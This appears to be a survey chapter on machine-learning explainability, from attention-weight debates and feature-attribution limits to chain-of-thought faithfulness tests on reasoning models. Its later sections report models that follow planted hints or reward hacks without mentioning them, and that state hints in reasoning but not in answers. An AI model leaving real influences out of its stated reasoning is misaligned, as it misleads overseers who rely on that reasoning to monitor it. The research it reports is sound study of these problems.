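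To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace froze the rest of the network and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in text classification. They often found very different weights that met this limit. For one hostile film review, the original network attended to "waste", which seems a good reason to call the review negative. The new weights emphasized "was", but the output was still 0.01, or almost certainly negative. But when the network had correctly picked up signs of diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words carried nearly all the evidence.

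Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the correlation results but rejected the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing those weights by hand breaks the model under study. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, which leaves a lot of freedom to find some combination that gives the same answer. They had not shown that any real network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be worth having even if it is not the only one.

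They ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight every word equally. On two news datasets it performed almost as well as before, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.96 and 0.93. They dropped these datasets because, as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Ordinary variation.** They trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. On some texts the weights varied a good deal without anyone trying to change them, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights less surprising.
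- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On the diabetes task its F1 score was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with the original network's weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. On three of the four remaining datasets they were also much worse guides for the simple model.

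The last test supports both sides. Networks with different attention weights can make the same predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that researchers should not treat the weights as the one true account. The guide test suggests that the weights are not arbitrary, because they pick out words that are useful for the task. But it does not show that those words produced this network's output.

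Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that on some definitions a plausible account is enough. Both papers studied recurrent networks, so neither settled the matter for Transformers. Later work tried to improve attention rather than abandon it. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision changed, and found that attention multiplied by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone. But *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needed attention to be faithful when saliency methods already existed.

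### When the methods disagree

Saliency methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist had used two methods to explain a loan denial, and found that the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under the other.

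The data scientists did not expect the scores themselves to match. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

where *T*<sub>a</sub> and *T*<sub>b</sub> are the two sets of top features. A stricter measure, rank agreement, also requires the features to be in the same positions. Suppose one method ranks a refused applicant's debt ratio first, late payments second and credit history third, and another ranks late payments first, debt ratio second and employment third. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero.

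They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the criminal records, which had seven. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and SHAP, which scored the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between pixel scores was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

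Two explanation methods can rank features differently without either being miscalculated. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad ignore how far a feature is from a baseline, while the other two take it into account. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways, but the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, a model people can read directly.

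That does not help a data scientist who has to act on one of them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses about how to resolve the conflict either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or were some form of "I don't know". The situation has not obviously improved. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who between them had used 16 feature attribution techniques. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.

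### The impossibility theorem

A refused applicant probably wants to know whether a change, such as a higher income, would help. Many people take a positive attribution score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the score alone can't reliably support that conclusion for a large group of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

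The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, which may be one example or a whole dataset. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, as a black image or a set of other applicants normally does. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and still vary freely outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

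A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a bank's model uses only income. The applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is $20,000. The model gives a 60% chance of approval at the first figure and 20% at the second, so completeness fixes the score for income at the difference, 0.4. But the model could behave in many ways between and beyond those two points. If the chance rises steadily with income, earning more would help the applicant. If it climbs to 80% at $40,000 and then falls, passing through 60% at $50,000, earning more would hurt. Income gets a score of 0.4 in both cases. Two models can also treat everyone who earns around $50,000 identically and still give income different scores, because they differ at $20,000. Linearity extends the example to models with many features.

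Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any test that uses only the score:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

In this example, specificity is the chance of recognising a model where income helps, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising one where it hurts, each measured on the model of its kind that is hardest to recognise. A perfect test would score 1 on both. Under the theorem, the two scores can never add up to more than 1, a total that flipping a coin already reaches with one half on each.

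This is a worst-case result that covers every model in the family, including ones that training might never produce. It also has exceptions. Most methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may still fail for such small changes, because they depend on how the model behaves far from that input.

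To test whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers trained neural networks on real tables and images. They moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded the true effect and checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was near chance. These results make the theorem harder to dismiss as a curiosity, though they don't show that the scores are useless for other purposes.

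The mistake can have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry requirements had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. That conclusion may have been true, but the theorem shows that the scores could not establish it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the applicant, that means entering higher incomes and recording the decisions. This is slow if there are many questions, and each answer covers only the changes somebody tried.

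*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and rent usually rise together, one model may rely on income while an equally accurate one relies on rent. Faithful rankings of the features will then differ between the two models. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one model or leaves income and rent unranked.

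### Lipton's complaint and Rudin's alternative

In 2016, before any of these tests, Lipton had raised the more basic problem that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. They wanted interpretable models for many reasons, including trust, fairness and learning about causes. Without a stated goal, nobody could show that a method had failed. According to Slack and colleagues, Lipton also held that post-hoc explanations could never definitively prove or disprove that a model was unfair.

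The complaint still seems to apply. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of questions.

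Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. An explanation that matched the original model on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some people, and a defendant has no way of knowing whether they are one of them. A short list of rules or a points system needs no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful entries such as past convictions.

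There are several objections to this:

- **Accuracy.** Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often predict better than simple ones. Rudin's answer is more convincing for loan forms than for photographs or ordinary text.
- **Availability.** Nobody knows how to build a readable version of a large language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose co-authors include Rudin, accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for such models.
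- **Hidden bias.** A model can be completely open and still discriminate through something correlated with race, such as a postcode. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who made this point.
- **Human error.** In one experiment that Krishna and colleagues cite, supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing mistakes.

None of these justifies using an opaque model where a readable one works equally well. Slack's attack would be pointless against a printed scorecard, because the regulator could see the rule about race. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for many decisions about credit and bail, but it is much less useful to someone who has already decided to use a language model.

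### Four lessons

The tests and arguments of these years support four lessons:

1. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful.
2. An explanation should change when the model changes in a way that matters to its output.
3. Someone can make an explanation look good while the model does something else.
4. Methods that answer different questions will disagree, even when each one is calculated correctly.

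## How did models come to explain themselves in words?

Heat maps and feature scores take some training to read. While some researchers argued over whether to believe them, others were building networks that produced explanations in ordinary sentences.

### Captions for birds and a commentary for a frog

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and gives a reason. An ordinary caption might describe a western grebe as a large bird with a white neck and a black back, which would also fit a Laysan albatross. The researchers wanted the system to mention the grebe's red eye, which distinguishes the two species.

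One network identifies the species of bird in the photograph. A second network receives the image and the predicted species, and writes the sentence word by word. Training rewarded the second network for sentences that resembled people's descriptions of the same picture, and for sentences from which a separate text classifier could guess the species. Neither reward depended on what the first network had used to identify the bird. The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds and had not been asked to explain a classification.

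The species label also influences the wording. Hendricks and colleagues pointed out that if the second network mistook a red eye for a red eyebrow, the label would make "red eye" more likely. This probably improves the caption, but the sentence may reflect what grebes usually look like as much as what this photograph shows.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model determined its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose to generate justifications because they thought these would be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

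Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, went further and developed a method for explaining a program's behaviour as if a human had done it. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They matched 225 remarks to moves and used them to write rules for generating many more. They then trained a translation network to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a remark. They said explicitly that the network's remarks need not reflect how the program chose its moves.

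Fifty-three adults then watched three robots perform the same task identically. One gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction most often, and one felt able to get into its mind. The network that produced its remarks had learned from human players, so the remarks were probably a better guide to what those players had been thinking than to how the robot chose its moves.

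### Human reasons as training data

Larger collections of human reasons soon followed. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) started with a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They paid more than 6,000 people to write reasons for the labels. For example, one person explained that "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick means using one's hands.

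The workers saw the correct label and explained why it was right, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about networks that imitate human reasons applies here.

Camburu and colleagues hoped that reasons would be harder to fake than labels. Networks can often predict the label from the second sentence alone, because words such as "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network given only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right, but a similar one got only about seven of 100 explanations right. This is good evidence that producing a correct explanation takes more than a simple shortcut. It doesn't show that a network that produces a correct explanation used that explanation to choose the label.

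In one design, the network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 84.0%, the same as without explanations, but when it chose the correct label, only 35% of its explanations were correct. In the second design, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label after reading only that explanation. In the best version, 64% of the explanations were correct, but accuracy was about two points lower.

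The second design was an early case of an explanation that helps produce the answer, since the label is predicted from the text alone. But the network that writes the text is as opaque as before, and it may in effect determine the label and encode it in the phrasing. For example, the workers often wrote "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for pairs with neither relation. A network given only the human explanations predicted the right label 96.8% of the time.

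By 2020, models no longer needed a special design to explain their answers. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to write a reason after its answer whenever the word "explain" came before the input. Given a hostile film review, it would write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". On e-SNLI, raters judged that 90% of the model's explanations supported their labels, compared with 78% of the human ones.

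Narang and colleagues thought the model had learned some of the quirks of each dataset's explanations, not that it explained itself better than people do. They warned that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Their training method encourages this by making the model more likely to write what a person wrote, which favours an invented reason that sounds human over an accurate one that does not.

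### Contradictions and leaks

A model's written explanations can contradict each other more plainly than heat maps can. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictions in the earlier model that wrote an explanation before making its prediction. They took one of its explanations and reversed the meaning, for instance by deleting "not". A second network then generated a new input that might lead the model to write the reversed explanation.

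In one case, the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model wrote that snowboarding is done outside. When it was "The guy is outside", the model wrote that snowboarding is not done outside and labelled the pair a contradiction.

The search started from 9,824 test cases and found about 443 distinct contradictions with realistic inputs, a success rate of 4.5%. Three manual searches had found none, so a user might not notice the problem for a long time.

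A contradiction between a model's explanations means that either the explanations or the model's decisions are at fault, but it does not show which. Camburu and colleagues imagined asking a model two questions about a photograph of a dog. The model might detect the dog when processing one question and miss it when processing the other. The explanations "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be faithful to what the model detected.

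In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that when explanations are tested by whether they help someone predict the model's output, an explanation can pass by simply giving the output away. For example, "The answer is exhaustion because runners get exhausted" makes the output easy to predict without describing how the model works. They estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on a set of common-sense questions.

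Their solution was to separate the leaking explanations from the others. An observer, in this case another T5 model, predicts the output with and without the explanation. The score is the average of the gains in the two groups:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

where each Δ is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak, and that they raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy is an impressive 96%, but the adjusted score is the average of 20 and −10, or 5 points.

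One of the designs that Hase and colleagues tested worked much like WT5. Given its explanations, the observer predicted 99.97% of the model's outputs on e-SNLI, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. On the common-sense questions it was −1.3, indistinguishable from zero, while human explanations scored 14.7. These scores depend on an artificial observer that agreed only moderately with human ones, so small differences mean little. Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

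### Writing the steps before the answer

A separate line of research used written reasons mainly to get better answers. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, a 2017 paper on algebra problems, introduced 100,000 questions with written steps leading to each answer. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then writes 86. Models trained on numbers of up to eight digits could use the scratchpad to add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, while models without one failed completely.

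Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar behaviour with no extra training. They put a few solved problems, usually eight, in front of a new question and wrote out the steps of each solution. One question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples contained only answers, the model replied 27. When they contained steps, it got the right answer, 9, in roughly this way:

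1. Since the examples contain steps, the network is likely to begin with a step too.
2. After the network has added a number of tokens, the text ends in "23 - 20 =", and "3" becomes a likely continuation.
3. The "3" is now part of the input. When the network gets to the next sum, it can use that number without repeating the subtraction.
4. By the time the text reads "The answer is", it already contains "3 + 6 = 9", so the network only has to copy the 9.

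On a benchmark of maths word problems, chains of thought more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. (PaLM was Google's largest language model at the time.) They helped very little or lowered scores on problems with a single step. They also helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the written steps mattered. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra runs of the network but no words. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer, as WT5 did. In both cases it did about as well as it did without a chain of thought. This is fairly strong evidence that, on these problems, the answer depended on the steps written before it.

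The content of the examples seems to matter less than one might expect. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies in which chains of thought still helped when the examples contained incorrect steps, or when the prompt just included the phrase "let's think step by step".

Wei and colleagues made a cautious claim about interpretability. They called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggested how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. They left open how to fully describe the computations behind an answer, and whether the network was "actually" reasoning. The steps were also not guaranteed to be correct. Of the 50 chains they read that ended in a right answer, two had reached it by coincidence.

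### Reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting relies on what a model has already learned. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which had instead been trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method. The model writes many attempts at problems whose final answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the chains grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. Google and Anthropic had released similar models by early 2025.

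Reasoning models changed what training rewards. WT5 learned to write reasons like a person's, while a reasoning model is rewarded mostly for getting the answer right. Its training therefore does less to encourage text that sounds plausible and more to encourage text that helps it reach the answer. But a model can be rewarded even if its text doesn't accurately describe how it got there. The text may not even be readable. One early version of R1 mixed languages in its chains of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.

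Companies also differed in what they let people read. DeepSeek showed users R1's whole chain, but OpenAI showed them only a summary of o1's.

### Why written steps can be part of the computation

A chain of thought can affect the model's answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards, which *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes as simply another run of the model. This difference is easy to overlook. For example, *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey by Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, lists WT5 and chain-of-thought prompting in the same table of explanation methods.

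The argument that the chain of thought can be part of the computation starts from a limit on Transformers. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, though each can do a great deal of work in parallel. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, a single run may not be enough to solve it.

Writing gets around this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the process as

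$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x)\cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big)$$

where *x* is the question, *f* is the network, which reads a text and returns one token, and the dot means adding that token to the end. After *k* rounds, the network has written *k* tokens and read each of them back in. A network with 50 layers that writes 200 tokens can pass a result through 10,000 layers in sequence.

The network can also use activations from earlier positions in the text, but each layer can use only what the layer below it computed there. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom in a later step only as a written token.

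Some problems do seem to need a chain of written steps. Li and colleagues trained small Transformers on three problems that computer scientists believe require many steps in sequence. One was like working out the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The networks needed only a few layers to succeed when they wrote out a chain, but without one they needed a great many layers or failed entirely. Li and colleagues also proved that *T* written tokens are enough for a Transformer to solve any problem that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can solve.

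The length of the chain matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about ten steps for 1,000 tokens. A chain that grows in proportion to the input is enough to keep track of the cups.

These results rely on widely believed but unproven conjectures about which problems need many steps in sequence, and some of the proofs use slightly idealised networks. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. They also concern problems that grow without limit, but a large network may have enough layers for the versions people ask about.

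The proofs also don't require the chain to be in readable English. In a typical construction, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the tokens record the state of an imaginary computer. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by London and Kanade that even wordless "pause" tokens make a Transformer more powerful. The row of dots didn't help Wei's model, but that model hadn't been trained to use it. Anyone reading a chain therefore has to assume that the model uses the words roughly as people do.

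### Problems the network can solve without writing

The argument doesn't apply when the network can find the answer in a single run. To tell whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, one only needs to know whether the number of flips is odd or even. Li and colleagues found that a Transformer with one layer could learn this kind of problem without a chain of thought. The largest PaLM model could solve Wei and colleagues' coin problems without writing any steps. It wrote sensible steps when prompted to, but may not have needed them.

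Many decisions that people want explained are probably more like the coin than the cups. A model that reads a loan application has to weigh a debt ratio, some late payments and perhaps a dozen other entries, and it can compare most of them in parallel. It may be strongly inclined to reject the applicant before it writes a word. Its chain of thought could then be much like WT5's explanations, a plausible case for a decision already made, except that the model writes it before stating the decision.

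Even when a model has to write out its steps to complete a long calculation, that need determines only part of what it writes. It might include every intermediate sum but leave out the hint in the question that led it to choose the method. To find out which parts of a chain of thought affect the answer, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing a step or cutting the chain short.

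## Are the reasons a model writes down the ones that moved it?

Editing a chain of thought shows whether the written reasons affect the answer. It can't reveal an influence that the model left out, so researchers also plant influences in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions them.

### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning of an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, including school science, algebra and logic puzzles. Most of its chains of thought were three to six sentences long. The researchers tried four edits:

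- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake, and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, as Wei and colleagues had done.

One question said that 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and then chose 4.67%. The question still contained the right figure, so the model was evidently relying on the written reasoning.

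The chain affected the model's answers far more on some questions than on others. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the easiest set, the model got 96% right with or without a chain. This fits the idea that models depend on written steps mainly when they can't find the answer in a single run. But the chain could also affect answers without improving them much. On the logic questions it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cuts and mistakes in the chain changed those answers more often than any others except the algebra answers.

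Rewording the chain had almost no effect on accuracy, so the model was probably using the content of the sentences, not a code hidden in their phrasing. The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy.

Larger models depended less on their chains. On seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern with addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. They suggested that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model. That advice applies to tasks of a fixed difficulty, but people tend to give better models harder tasks, and a model may need its chain for those.

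If the answer stays the same after the edits, that does not prove the reasoning was false. Lanham and colleagues pointed out that a model could settle on an answer first and still describe its reasons accurately. It might also correct for a planted mistake without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that models sometimes do this with their own mistakes. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) add that if a model can answer without the chain, the test doesn't show whether it is ignoring its reasoning or just relying on the question.

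Later studies have made these tests more specific. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a chain tests whether the model needs it, while planting an error tests whether a wrong step affects what the model writes next. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions and tracks the network's activations to find where in the chain steps most influence the answer.

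### Adding a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice problems with an irrelevant cue in the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The models usually argued for the option the cue pointed to and almost never mentioned the cue.

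In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which, unlike the two models tested earlier, are reasoning models. They asked each exam question twice, once as written and once with a hint. The hint might be a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, or an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

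The score is the share of answers switched to the hinted option in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. It switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, so the score is 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 answers don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

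Some of those 200 switches might have happened anyway, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The Anthropic study corrected for this by looking at switches to options that nobody had hinted at. Each question has two of these, once the original answer and the hinted one are set aside. Say the model switched to one of the two on 80 questions, or about 40 for each option. Then about 40 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The hint caused the other 160, and the score rises to 50/160, or 31%. In general,

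$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{M}{S_{\text{hint}} - S_{\text{other}}/(n-2)}$$

where *M* is the number of mentions, *S*<sub>hint</sub> and *S*<sub>other</sub> are the numbers of switches to the hinted option and to the remaining ones, and *n* is the number of options. The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which won't be true if the model was already torn between two of them.

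Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the scores a little at first, but they soon levelled off. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

The Anthropic study also tested reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. It trained models in settings where following a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

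Hint tests have a big advantage over most tests of faithfulness because the researchers know what changed the answer, having added it themselves. They still have to decide what it means when the model doesn't mention the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the hint at all, and so can't be expected to mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the omission alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness.

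### What counts as a mention

Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its score.

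R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and his judge had a broader definition of a mention. He also didn't correct for chance switches, but that correction can only raise a score, so omitting it doesn't explain his higher result. The gap between the two studies is a good reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of R1.

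Young scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any chain containing a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", counted as mentioning the hint, and three other language models judged the rest.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Score from Claude Sonnet 4 | Score from phrases and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
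| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A model might mention that opinion in its chain of thought and then argue for the same answer entirely from chemistry. The phrase search would count this as a mention, but a judge might well decide that the stated argument did not depend on the professor. The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve by phrase search and seventh by Claude's judgement. Claude's stricter question is more relevant to someone who wants to know why a model answered as it did, but Young did not check either method against human labels.

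Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on...*, reports the same pattern for every Claude model it tested and for twenty other models. One plausible explanation is that the model has to address a wrong hint in its reasoning because the hint conflicts with its own working, while a right hint creates no such conflict. If so, tests like Young's that use only wrong hints will overstate how often models generally acknowledge hints.

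The LessWrong tests include much newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning for many of these, and for all the GPT and Gemini models. If the summary doesn't mention something that influenced the answer, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summary may have omitted it.

Two other studies from 2026 changed how the hint reached the model. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* disguised the hint, for example as arithmetic, so that the model had to work out which answer it pointed to. The eleven models rarely followed such a hint without mentioning it, even when it was easy enough to decode without writing anything down. So it can't only be that they needed to write the steps out. The study suggests that training may have made this a habit, but doesn't establish it. Nobody had told the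 models to hide what they were doing, and a model with a reason to hide it might behave differently.

The other study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), looked at preferences that a model might act on when it works as an agent. All 15 models were less likely to write that they would act on a preference if the prompt implied it instead of stating it. They were also less likely to do so if the preference came from a tool's output, such as a search result or a file, than if the user had stated it. This is worrying for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to check on agents, because agents get much of their information from tools.

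### The reasoning and the visible answer

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and the answer that the user normally sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two using nearly the same data. It searched both texts for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
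|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning does not mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse almost never happened. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest share of cases where the hint appeared only in the reasoning, at 19.6%.

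Where models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When they followed the professor, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they followed an answer key obtained without permission, they mentioned it in the reasoning but not in the answer 62.7% of the time. That figure was even higher, at 72.2%, for the hint about the model's own earlier answer, which is hardly embarrassing, so these results don't establish that the models were hiding something embarrassing.

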